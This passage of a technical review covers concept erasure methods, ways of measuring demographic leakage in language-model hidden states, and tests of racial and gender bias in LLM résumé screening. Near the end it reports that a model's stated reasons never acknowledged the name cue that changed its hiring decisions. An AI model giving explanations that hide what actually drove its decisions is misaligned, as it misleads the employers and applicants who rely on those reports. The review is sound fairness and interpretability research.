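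The relevant row depends on who uses the erased vectors. If a company adds the erasure step to a finished classifier without changing anything else, the 8.4 points describe what applicants will experience. If it gives the vectors to developers who train their own classifiers, 15.8 is the better forecast. Reporting only the 8.4 figure would make erasure look almost three times as effective as it is for those developers.

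The same distinction matters when comparing methods. INLP's procedure ends with refitting, so if the biography experiment followed it in full, its gap of 9.5 points should be compared with LEACE's 15.8. On that comparison, INLP has the smaller gap, possibly because it worked within occupations, but it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, while LEACE lowered it by only 1.2.

### Same average, different groups

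A small example shows how much information can remain when the averages are equal. Suppose each person's hidden state is a single number and the two groups are the same size. Half of group A is at −1 and half at 1, while half of group B is at −3 and half at 3, so both groups average zero.

A constant prediction of 50% for each group has a log loss of 0.693. Any linear predictor that uses the number does worse. If its score for group B is 0.5x, for instance, its loss falls a little for the people at 3 but rises much more for those at −3, and the average is 0.838. The number therefore linearly guards the group, and LEACE would leave it unchanged.

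The rule "group B if the number is above 2" is nevertheless right for everyone in group A and half of group B, which makes it 75% accurate. This rule is also linear, since it compares a weighted number with a cut-off, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because accuracy isn't a convex loss. The matching predictor, with a score of x − 2, has a log loss of 1.42, twice that of the constant, because it gives the people at −3 a high probability of being in the wrong group. Training an attacker on log loss would therefore never produce this rule, but trying out different cut-offs would.

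A nonlinear attacker can do better still, identifying every person's group correctly from the distance from zero, which is 1 for everyone in group A and 3 for everyone in group B.

So even a linear rule can beat chance when linear leakage is zero in the formal sense, and its accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100%. If everyone in group A is at 0, while 99% of group B is at 1 and 1% is at −99, the averages are again equal, but a cut-off at 0.5 is right 99.5% of the time when the groups are the same size.

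The example also shows that erasure doesn't guarantee demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Belrose and colleagues show that equal averages give every linear predictor the same average score in both groups, which they call statistical parity. But a classifier that selected everyone above 2 would select half of group B and nobody in group A, a gap of 50 percentage points.

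Ravfogel and colleagues define gender as guarded if no linear classifier can predict it more accurately than guessing the majority. The number in the example does not meet this definition. In practice, they check for guarding with classifiers trained on convex losses, which would miss the 75% rule, so the test they use to decide when to stop is weaker than their definition.

### Three attackers on the tweets

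After INLP was applied to the tweets, a linear attacker reached 66.6% and a nonlinear attacker reached 86.7%, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. In a third study, *Shielded Representations*, Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) used a larger network to measure leakage on tweets from the same collection.

| | Han and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Iskander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
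| Vectors that INLP cleaned | Fixed DeepMoji vectors, 2,304 numbers | Hidden state of a trained sentiment classifier, 300 numbers | DeepMoji vectors |
| Attacker | Linear support vector classifier | Small neural network | Neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units |
| Leakage without INLP (%) | 92.1 | 87.9 | 75.7 |
| Leakage after INLP (%) | 66.6 | 86.7 | 62.3 |

The attacker's type doesn't fully explain the differences in leakage. Both nonlinear attackers should have found more than the linear one, but Iskander and colleagues' network found less. The leakage it measured was much lower even before erasure, so the data or the vectors must have differed too.

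The highest figure is also odd, because Shen and colleagues report using 300 gender or dialect classifiers for INLP on a hidden state of 300 numbers. If each classifier had removed a new direction, nothing would have remained and the attacker would have scored 50%. Either many of the classifiers must have removed nothing, or the procedure differed from the description. The 20-point gap between the two studies therefore doesn't measure the difference between linear and nonlinear attackers.

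Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment with word vectors gives a cleaner comparison because it tests both attackers on the same vectors. INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Even two nonlinear attackers can get different results. A support vector classifier with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries around groups of similar vectors, scored no better than chance in the same experiment. When Iskander and colleagues repeated the test with that type of attacker on the same set of word vectors, it scored 94.4% after INLP. One likely cause is that they compared only two groups of words, leaving out the neutral words that INLP had originally trained on. They may also have removed a different number of directions. Another likely cause is the kernel's width, which sets how close two vectors must be to count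 as similar. With an unsuitable width, the attacker fails even if the information is there.

### Erasing curved patterns

Iskander and colleagues extended INLP to nonlinear patterns by replacing its linear classifiers with neural networks. A network f gives each vector a score, positive for one group and negative for the other, so a score of zero means that it can't decide. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), moves each vector towards the nearest place with a score of zero:

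x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes as each number in x increases. For a linear f without a constant term, the formula is the same as INLP's. The networks are piecewise linear, so a single step lands exactly on the boundary if it stays within one linear piece. A new network then learns to predict the attribute from the moved vectors, and the procedure repeats.

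The procedure stops when a new network's accuracy at predicting gender comes within 2 points of the majority share, or when accuracy on the main task falls below 98% of its original value. Iskander and colleagues tested the result with a network with two hidden layers, deliberately stronger than the one-layer networks used for the erasing. The table shows results for the biographies with a frozen BERT, where chance accuracy for gender is about 54%.

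| Method | Occupation accuracy (%) | RMS gap (points) | Gender leakage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 |
| IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 |

INLP barely reduced leakage to this attacker. IGBP removed about two-thirds of the leakage above chance, and it left a smaller gap than INLP with less loss of accuracy. On the tweets, IGBP lowered leakage from 75.7% to 56.5% and the gap from 30.2 to 9.2 points.

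Leakage of 69.7% is still about 16 points above chance. Either the stronger attacker found patterns that the one-layer networks had missed, or the accuracy limit ended the erasure early. With vectors from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the final accuracy was 77.5%, almost exactly 98% of the original 79.1%, which suggests that the limit ended the erasure early in that case.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can protect an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without damaging other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form. No feasible attacker would find it, but an eraser couldn't identify what to remove either. Two years later, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the general problem as largely open.

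Methods from 2026 bring attackers' accuracy much closer to chance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train an encoder to minimise a statistic that, in theory, is zero only if the encoder's output vectors and the attribute are independent. They ran several nonlinear attackers and reported the accuracy of the best one. On frozen BERT vectors, the best earlier method left that accuracy 8 points above chance for the biographies and 9 to 12 points above chance for two tweet tasks. Obliviator reduced it to roughly chance on all three.

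Erasing gender lowers accuracy on the main task, predicting occupations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares its method with Obliviator on BERT's biography vectors, at the point where attackers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy. Occupation accuracy was 56% with Obliviator, or 61% when it used occupation labels during erasure. It was about 74% with the paper's method, which did not use those labels.

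It trains two networks together, an encoder that compresses each vector and a decoder that reconstructs the original from the compressed version and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop it without making reconstruction harder, and a penalty on dependence between the compressed version and gender encourages this. Simai and colleagues proved that if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed version is exactly independent of gender, the encoder removes gender completely and keeps everything else. The proof assumes that everything else is independent of gender, an assumption they call idealised.

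Biographies break this assumption because men and women have different mixes of occupations, and a classifier that hides this difference must make mistakes. In Shen and colleagues' training data, the way to assign both genders the same mix with the fewest mistakes is to give women the men's mix, which mislabels at least 22.7% of women, or 10.5% of everyone. An occupation classifier on fully erased vectors could therefore be at most 89.5% accurate on these people. The 74% accuracy is well below that limit, so most of the errors have other causes.

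Akbari and colleagues found further evidence that the accuracy lost to erasure varies. With vectors from the larger model DeepSeek and access to the occupation labels, accuracy fell only mildly as erasure became complete. But when they skewed a tweet dataset so that dialect correlated with sentiment, erasing dialect reduced accuracy more as the skew grew stronger.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a more general ceiling, on the total information that the erased vectors Z can keep about the original vectors X once they reveal nothing about the attribute A:

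I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the vector that remains for someone who knows the attribute. If every vector belongs to only one group, as the analysis assumes, this equals the vector's total information minus the attribute's information, which is one bit for two equally large groups. In principle, perfect erasure could therefore remove only one bit. But reaching this limit requires favourable data. The bound also counts all information equally, so vectors could keep nearly all of it in a form from which no ordinary classifier could predict occupations.

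Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees describe the ideal end point, not what training actually reaches, and warn that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection.

### Reporting a leakage figure

A leakage figure should be reported with the type of attacker, since the same word vectors gave 49.3% with a linear attacker and 85.0% with a small network. After linear erasure, testing with a linear attacker mostly confirms that the method worked as intended. A nonlinear attacker of a different design from the eraser gives a more informative test. Reporting the best result from several, as Akbari and colleagues do, is better still, provided that the choice doesn't rely on the test data.

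Readers also need to know how many training examples there were and how they were distributed across groups and task classes. A linear attacker on BERT's vectors has 769 weights to learn. Iskander and colleagues' network has about 657,000, so with a few hundred biographies it might fail for lack of data.

The radial-kernel attacker scored at chance in one study and 94.4% in another, so a report should state which settings the researchers tried and whether they chose them again after erasure. Settings that work well on the original vectors may work badly on the erased ones, which would make the erasure look more successful than it was.

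The chance level belongs in the report, because 56% is 6 points above chance on balanced tweets but only about 2 points above on the biographies.

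## Measuring how easily an attribute can be extracted with description length

Suppose two encoders turn biographies into vectors, and an attacker can predict gender from either set with 90% accuracy. The attacker needs 200 training biographies to reach that score with the first encoder and 50,000 with the second. Both encoders have the same measured leakage, but an attacker with a few hundred labelled biographies could exploit only the first.

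*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that accounts for the effort needed to extract an attribute. It counts the bits needed to send the attribute's labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The easier the labels are to learn from the hidden states, the fewer bits are needed.

### Sending the labels in blocks

Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of n texts, but only Alice knows each author's group. She sends Bob the labels by online coding:

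1. Alice and Bob agree on the attacker's design, its random starting weights, its training procedure and how to divide the texts into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels of the first block at full price. With K groups, each label costs log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two groups.
3. Both train the attacker on that block. They started from the same weights and used the same data, so they now have identical attackers, and Alice never has to send the weights.
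4. Alice uses the attacker's predictions to encode the next block. If the attacker gave the correct group a probability of p, the label costs −log₂ p bits.
5. Both retrain the attacker on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

A label costs 0.15 bits if the attacker gave the correct group a probability of 90%, but 3.3 bits if it gave it 10%, so confident mistakes are expensive. Let tᵢ be the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S the number of blocks, and θᵢ the attacker's weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. With y for a label and h for a hidden state, the total is

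L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(y | h, θᵢ)

The sum runs over all labels after the first block, and each label in block i + 1 uses the weights θᵢ. Compression compares this total with the cost of sending everything at full price:

compression = n log₂ K / L(online)

A value of 1 means that the hidden states saved nothing. The table shows two attackers that each help to send 1,000 binary labels.

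| | Labels at 1 bit | Labels at 0.9 bits | Labels at 0.5 bits | Total bits | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 100 | 100 | 800 | 590 | 1.69 |
| Slow learner | 200 | 400 | 400 | 760 | 1.32 |

Both end at 0.5 bits per label, so a test of the finished attackers would find no difference. If Bob had been given the finished attacker at the start, either set of labels would have taken 500 bits to send. Voita and Titov interpret the excess, here 90 and 260 bits, as the number of bits needed to describe the model.

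They also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the attacker's weights explicitly, using a number of bits that depends on how precise the weights need to be. The two codes gave similar results in their experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which online coding gave much tighter estimates. Online coding is also easier to implement, because it only requires training an ordinary attacker on growing portions of the data.

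### Compression and fairness in two tasks

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested whether compression reflects a model's fairness. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on training data altered to reduce bias, then measured how far a linear attacker could compress gender labels.

Their first task was predicting occupations from biographies. They scrubbed names and gendered words from the training texts, or balanced the genders within each occupation by either discarding biographies of the more common gender (subsampling) or repeating those of the rarer one (oversampling). The test data always had as many men as women in each occupation.

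Orgad and colleagues then froze each encoder and retrained the final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. They report the sum of the absolute true positive rate (TPR) gaps. The table shows the average gap per occupation in percentage points, which is this sum divided by 28.

| Training data | Compression | Average TPR gap | Average TPR gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
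| Oversampled | 8.52 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 7.2 | 7.1 |

Subsampling produced the smallest gap but hardly changed the compression, and much of the gap returned when the final layer was retrained on unbalanced data. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. The scrubbed model had the lowest compression, and its gap stayed about the same. Oversampling doubled the compression and led to the largest gap after retraining.

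In another experiment, they trained only a final layer on top of an unmodified RoBERTa. The average gap was 11.0 points with the original data, 5.8 with subsampling and 5.5 with oversampling. All three classifiers used the same encoder, with a compression of 10.1, so compression could not have predicted which was fairest.

The low compression after scrubbing may be due more to the texts than to the encoder. The attacker's accuracy was 90.7% on the original biographies and 68.8% after scrubbing, which suggests that the second figure was measured on scrubbed texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues' recurrent network had reached 68.2% directly from scrubbed biographies.

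The second task was coreference resolution, working out which expressions refer to the same person. For example, in "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy", "she" refers to the physician. The test sentences came in pairs, one that fits a stereotype about the occupation and one that contradicts it. Adding training texts with male entities replaced by female ones cut the difference in F1 between the two kinds of sentence from 6.6 to 2.3 points and lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50. Removing names had no significant effect on the F1 difference and raised compression slightly, to 2.07.

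The next table shows how closely compression tracked several fairness metrics. R² is the share of a metric's variation that a linear fit on compression accounts for, and it equals the squared correlation.

| Fairness metric | Occupations | Occupations, retrained | Coreference | Coreference, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of TPR gaps | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of TPR gaps with share of women | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
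| Sum of false positive rate gaps | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Gender difference in true labels, given the prediction | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

For occupations, retraining strengthened the relation with most metrics but almost removed the relation with false positive gaps. The subsampled models had the smallest false positive gaps before retraining and the largest afterwards. With another language model, DeBERTa, the R² for the sum of TPR gaps rose only from 0.00 to 0.20.

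The high values for coreference are partly due to the attacker's task. The attacker predicted whether an occupation is stereotypically male or female from the vector for the occupation word in a sentence with the pronoun masked. That association is close to the cause of the errors that the fairness metrics count, so a strong relation is less surprising than it would be if the attacker had predicted a person's gender.

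Each task also had only four versions of the training data. Orgad and colleagues trained ten models on each version, which makes the result for that version more precise but gives no evidence about other methods. For coreference, the four versions form two clusters, with and without the gender-swapped texts, and a straight line always fits two clusters well. For occupations, the four averages after retraining have a correlation of 0.87 between compression and the sum of TPR gaps. With four points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be distinguishable from chance.

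### Two studies of the same biographies

Orgad and colleagues recommend compression as an indicator of gender bias, whereas Shen and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy-based leakage and gaps. Their results are more similar than these conclusions suggest, since both studies found at most a weak relation for the finished occupation classifier, the one that would be used on people. The R² of 0.05 before retraining corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2.

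The stronger relation appeared only after retraining, which Shen and colleagues did not do in their comparison. Retraining gives every encoder a final layer trained on the same biased data. This replaces any final layer trained on balanced data, which can mask what its encoder contains, so the gaps depend more on differences between the encoders. Compression may therefore be more useful to someone planning to build a new classifier on an encoder than to someone auditing an existing classifier.

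The choice of methods could also explain part of the contrast. Shen and colleagues' gated model has complete leakage but small gaps, which weakens any correlation between the two. Orgad and colleagues changed only the training data and let the whole encoder adapt. Shen and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, mostly changed the training objective, and tested on biographies that kept the natural mix of men and women in each occupation.

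The choice of measure may matter too. Five of Shen and colleagues' eight methods had leakage above 97% on the biographies, and accuracies that close to 100% can't differ by much. Calculating both accuracy and compression for the same models, before and after retraining, would show how much the measure and the retraining each contribute.

### Where accuracy and description length disagree

Iskander and colleagues reported both measures for their erasure experiments. On BERT's biography vectors, linear erasure with INLP lowered a nonlinear attacker's accuracy only from 99.3% to 95.8%, but compression fell from 30.8 to 7.8. The attacker could still identify almost everyone's gender, but it needed more data or was less certain. Even the small drop in accuracy meant that its error rate rose sixfold, from 0.7% to 4.2%.

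Lower compression did not always mean a smaller gap. INLP and RLACE, another linear method, both left a root-mean-square TPR gap of 13.5 points, although RLACE had much higher compression, at 13.3. On the tweets, compression and accuracy ranked all the methods in the same order.

*Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* reports the description length itself, so higher values mean the attribute is harder to extract. "Noise" in the table means random noise added to the vectors for privacy.

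| Method | Tweets: leakage (%) | Tweets: description length | Biographies: leakage (%) | Biographies: description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.6 | 15.2 | 75.9 | 174.0 |
| Adversary | 88.1 | 16.2 | 69.5 | 206.8 |
| INLP | 80.3 | 24.8 | 59.9 | 253.4 |
| Noise | 66.3 | 21.1 | 62.2 | 241.2 |
| Noise and adversary | 61.7 | 22.9 | 56.9 | 257.9 |
| Random baseline | – | 31.3 | – | 265.4 |

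On the biographies, both measures rank the methods the same way. On the tweets, INLP has the longest description length of the five methods, even though an attacker can recover dialect with 80.3% accuracy. This may be because INLP removes the patterns that an attacker learns quickly and leaves nonlinear ones that take many examples to learn. INLP's description length varied by about 3.3 between runs, so its lead over the combined method could be due to chance.

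If the concern is a well-resourced attacker, 80.3% is the more relevant figure, and INLP offers less protection than noise. INLP could offer more protection than noise when the attacker has few labelled tweets. The learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples, would show where any change in order occurs.

An earlier study, *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), used description length to test an adversarial method on eight datasets. The method increased the description length of the protected attributes compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and attackers did little better than guessing, so the two measures largely agreed.

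### Why scores from different studies are not comparable

A raw description length grows with the number of labels, which is one reason the biographies in the table have much higher values than the tweets. Compression is the uniform code length divided by the description length, but it still depends on the size of the dataset. If the fast learner in the earlier example had 10,000 labels and each additional label took 0.5 bits, the total would be 5,090 bits. Compression would rise from 1.69 to 1.96 with no change in the encoder.

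The size of the first block limits compression because its labels are sent uncompressed. Voita and Titov send 0.1% of the labels this way, so compression can't exceed 1,000. Orgad and colleagues send 2%, which limits it to 50. Compression also depends on vector size. A longer vector gives the attacker more weights to learn, so the attacker will usually need more examples to find the information about gender, even if a single number contains all of it.

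Unequal group sizes raise compression even without leakage. If women wrote 80% of the texts, an attacker that assigns "woman" a probability of 80% for every text needs an average of 0.72 bits per label. Compression then approaches 1.39, although the attacker's predictions use no information about any individual.

Different software may even use different units. After their strongest erasure on tweets, Iskander and colleagues report a compression of 1.43, or 0.70 bits per label, for an attacker with 56.5% accuracy. An attacker whose confidence matches its accuracy can't use fewer bits per label than twice its error rate, which is 0.87 here. The likely explanation is that the software used natural logarithms for every block after the first. An attacker that learned nothing would then pay 0.693 per label instead of 1, and its compression would be

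1 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.693) = 1.43

On that scale, the value for no information is 1.43 instead of 1. The rankings would stay the same, but a reader who took 1 as the baseline would see leakage where there was almost none.

### Information that a given attacker can use

An attacker with unlimited computing power could decrypt any encrypted message, so in Shannon's information theory the encrypted text contains as much information as the original. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. Let V be the set of predictors that the attacker is allowed to use, such as all linear ones. The usable information in a hidden state h about an attribute A is

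I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h)

H_V(A) is the shortest average code length per label that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing h, and H_V(A | h) is the shortest achievable when the predictor sees h. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(A) − H_V(A | h) is Shannon's mutual information between A and h.

Usable information is defined for an attacker who has already found the best predictor in V. If the finished attackers in the earlier example are the best in V, both sets of hidden states contain 0.5 bits of usable information per label. Description length also reflects how hard it is to find that predictor from a limited number of examples.

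Processing can't add Shannon information, but it can make information usable. In the earlier example with one group at −1 or 1 and the other at −3 or 3, a linear attacker has zero usable information. If the next layer squares these values, the groups move to 1 and 9, and a linear attacker can separate them perfectly. An audit with a linear attacker might therefore find no leakage in one layer and complete leakage in the next.

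Xu and colleagues applied the theory to representations trained to hide sensitive attributes. On three datasets about income, credit and health, they hid the attribute from one family of attackers and then attacked with another. Each family usually extracted the least from the representations trained against it. In one case, a small neural network predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.857 (0.5 is guessing) from representations trained against an attacker that judged each person by similar training examples.

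The theory also gives scores for single texts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version that measures how many bits the input saves on one example, with a negative score if the predictor would do better without the input. Such scores could identify the people whose attribute is most exposed, as Elazar and Goldberg did by looking for tweets that nearly all their attackers classified correctly.

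### What the attacker learns by itself

A large attacker can memorise associations that have little to do with how the hidden states are organised. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this in part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. In its control task, each word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the attacker can succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

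selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear attacker scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and left accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

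Voita and Titov ran the same comparison with description length. An attacker using word vectors that ignore context was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Eight of the ten attacker designs were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

Low selectivity doesn't prove a flaw in the attacker. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. A random tag depends on the word's identity, which hidden states can also contain, so a high score on random tags may reflect the representation as well as memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low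 selectivity as inconclusive.

Control tasks need some adaptation for demographic attributes. If every text gets its own random label, nothing learned from the training texts applies to new ones, so the control score will be about 50% however much the attacker can memorise. A useful control has to preserve a shortcut that the attacker might take. For instance, when the same authors appear in the training and test data, giving all of an author's texts the same random label would test whether the attacker recognises individual writers.

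*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this approach to hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. Its probes could rely on a state's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position.

An equivalent control for biographies would shuffle gender labels within each occupation. The share of women among nurses would stay the same, but the label would no longer match the person. On Shen and colleagues' data, the best score on the shuffled labels would be about 62.7%, from guessing the more common gender in each occupation. An attacker that scored 66% on the real labels would beat the majority guess of 53.9% by 12 points, but this control by only about 3.

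## Whether a classifier uses what it encodes: résumé screening by language models

Suppose an attacker predicts gender from a classifier's hidden states with 95% accuracy, and the classifier's true positive rate is 20 points lower for women than for men. Neither figure shows that gender affects the classifier's decisions. The final layer may ignore the gender information, as it could in the example with one coordinate for sentiment and one for dialect. The gap may have another cause. For example, a screening program might select everyone with ten years of experience, which 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women have. The gap would be 20 points, even though the program would make the same decision for a man and a woman with the same résumé.

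To find out whether an attribute affects a decision, researchers have to change the attribute, either in the input or inside the model, and see whether the decision changes. Résumé screening by large language models is a useful case because researchers have done both with the same résumés.

### Swapping the name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models decide whether to interview candidates based on real résumés of IT workers, 111 in most experiments. They changed only the name and pronouns on each résumé, using ones that suggested a Black or white man or woman, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" and "Todd Baker (He/him)".

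Let D be 1 if the model recommends an interview and 0 if it does not, and let n be the number of résumés. The swap gap is the average change in the decision:

swap gap = (1/n) Σ [D(résumé i, Black name) − D(résumé i, white name)]

Only pairs with different answers affect it. If b résumés get an interview only with the Black name and w only with the white name, then

swap gap = (b − w)/n

flip rate = (b + w)/n

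The flip rate is worth reporting because changes in opposite directions cancel in the gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. With Llama-3.1-8B, the name changed the answer in 15.2% of pairs, but the gap was only 3.0 points in favour of Black applicants. About 2,180 changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one white name for another could also change the answer in a borderline case. A flip rate therefore needs a baseline from name swaps within the same group.

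GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

Karvonen and Marks found that the gap also depends heavily on the prompt. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a short prompt, the gaps were close to zero for most models. They then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. Averaged over the four instructions, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2.0 to 11.6 points for Mistral Small 24B. It reached 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o. Deleting the passages about diversity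 from Meta's text did not remove the effect. The gender gaps mostly favoured women and were usually smaller.

When the models had to give brief reasons first, the race gap shrank to 0.1 points for Gemini and 3.9 for GPT-4o. When they were also told to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, it grew to 7.4 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4o. Under this limit, with one of the four instructions, GPT-4o chose 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white ones, which is twice the rate, though a difference of only 6.3 points.

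The models' stated reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's answer changed with the demographic cue, and none of the model's explanations acknowledged the cue. An employer who checked the explanations instead of running a swap test would have missed the effect.

### What a swap covers

A swap test needs no true labels. Both versions of a résumé describe the same qualifications, so nobody has to decide who deserves an interview. But this also limits what the result means. If a share q of the résumés come from truly qualified people, then on the paired résumés

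swap gap = q × (TPR gap) + (1 − q) × (false positive rate gap)

If half the candidates are qualified, and the model favours Black candidates by 10 points among the qualified and white candidates by 10 points among the unqualified, the swap gap is zero because the two differences cancel. Detecting this pattern requires labels, or at least the flip rate, which would be 10% or more.

A swap also covers only the cues that researchers change. In the biography experiments, large gaps between men and women remained even without names and pronouns. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that languages helped the models infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Résumés with cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did systematically better than those with cues for Malay and Indian women, a difference that a test swapping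 only names would not have detected.

Karvonen and Marks also tested a different cue, adding membership in a college's alumni network to résumés without names. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory signalled white ones. With the Meta prompt, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B both favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points. But a college may also suggest prestige or a type of training, so this gap is harder to attribute to race than one caused by a name.

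Swapping several gender cues at once makes the test more realistic but makes it harder to tell which cue caused a difference. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. The male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. All five models gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

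To separate the causes, Keita and colleagues crossed the two kinds of cue on 300 résumés, for instance by combining a man's name with the description normally given to women. In this design, the two effects add up exactly:

total difference = effect of name, title and pronouns + effect of description

They tested four models in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. The description mattered in all eight combinations, but the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four. In those four, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the difference. Reporting only the total difference would have overstated how much the models reacted to gender itself, since "technical lead" can legitimately suggest a better-paid job than "people manager".

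The direction of the gender gap also depends on the decision. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to call back women, whereas every model in the salary study estimated higher pay for men. The choice of demographic cue can matter as much. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions.

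### Editing race and gender inside the model

The other test leaves the résumé alone and removes the attribute from the hidden state. If e(h) is the edited version of hidden state h, and f gives the probability of an interview, two quantities are of interest:

erasure effect = (1/n) Σ |f(hᵢ) − f(e(hᵢ))|

explained gap = swap gap before editing − swap gap after editing

The first measures how much the decisions depend on whatever the edit removed, and the second measures how much of the difference between groups disappears after the edit. In the two-coordinate example, erasing the dialect coordinate has no effect when its weight is zero and a large effect when dialect decides the label, although leakage is the same in both cases.

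Karvonen and Marks edited four open models. Using short, artificial decision scenarios instead of résumés, they computed the average hidden state for each group at every layer. They took the difference between the two averages, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender. With m for the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the edit is

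v′ = v − (v·u_race − m_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − m_gender) u_gender

The intervention gives every candidate roughly the same neutral position along both directions, at every token and layer. Setting the position to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models, probably because zero is far from the values they normally produce.

The next table shows interview rates with the Meta prompt, averaged over the four instructions. Its last column gives the change in points on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

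| Model | White, before (%) | Black, before (%) | White, after (%) | Black, after (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 | −0.5 |

Editing almost eliminated the race gap in all four models, which is good evidence that they had been using information along these directions. It also reduced the 7.6-point gap for the college cue to 1.0 point for Mistral and 2.2 points for Gemma-3 12B, both now in favour of the white-associated colleges. The directions came from scenarios that mentioned neither college, so the models probably responded to the colleges partly because of their association with race.

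The individual rates are less reassuring. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. That can't fully explain the results for Gemma-3 12B, because both groups' rates ended well above the rate either group had before. The edit must have removed or distorted something else that affected decisions, and the drop in the MMLU score also suggests some damage. With Mistral, the gap closed because the rate for Black candidates fell by almost 13 points, while the rate for white candidates barely changed. The surgeon classifier's rates in the biography experiments became equal in the same way.

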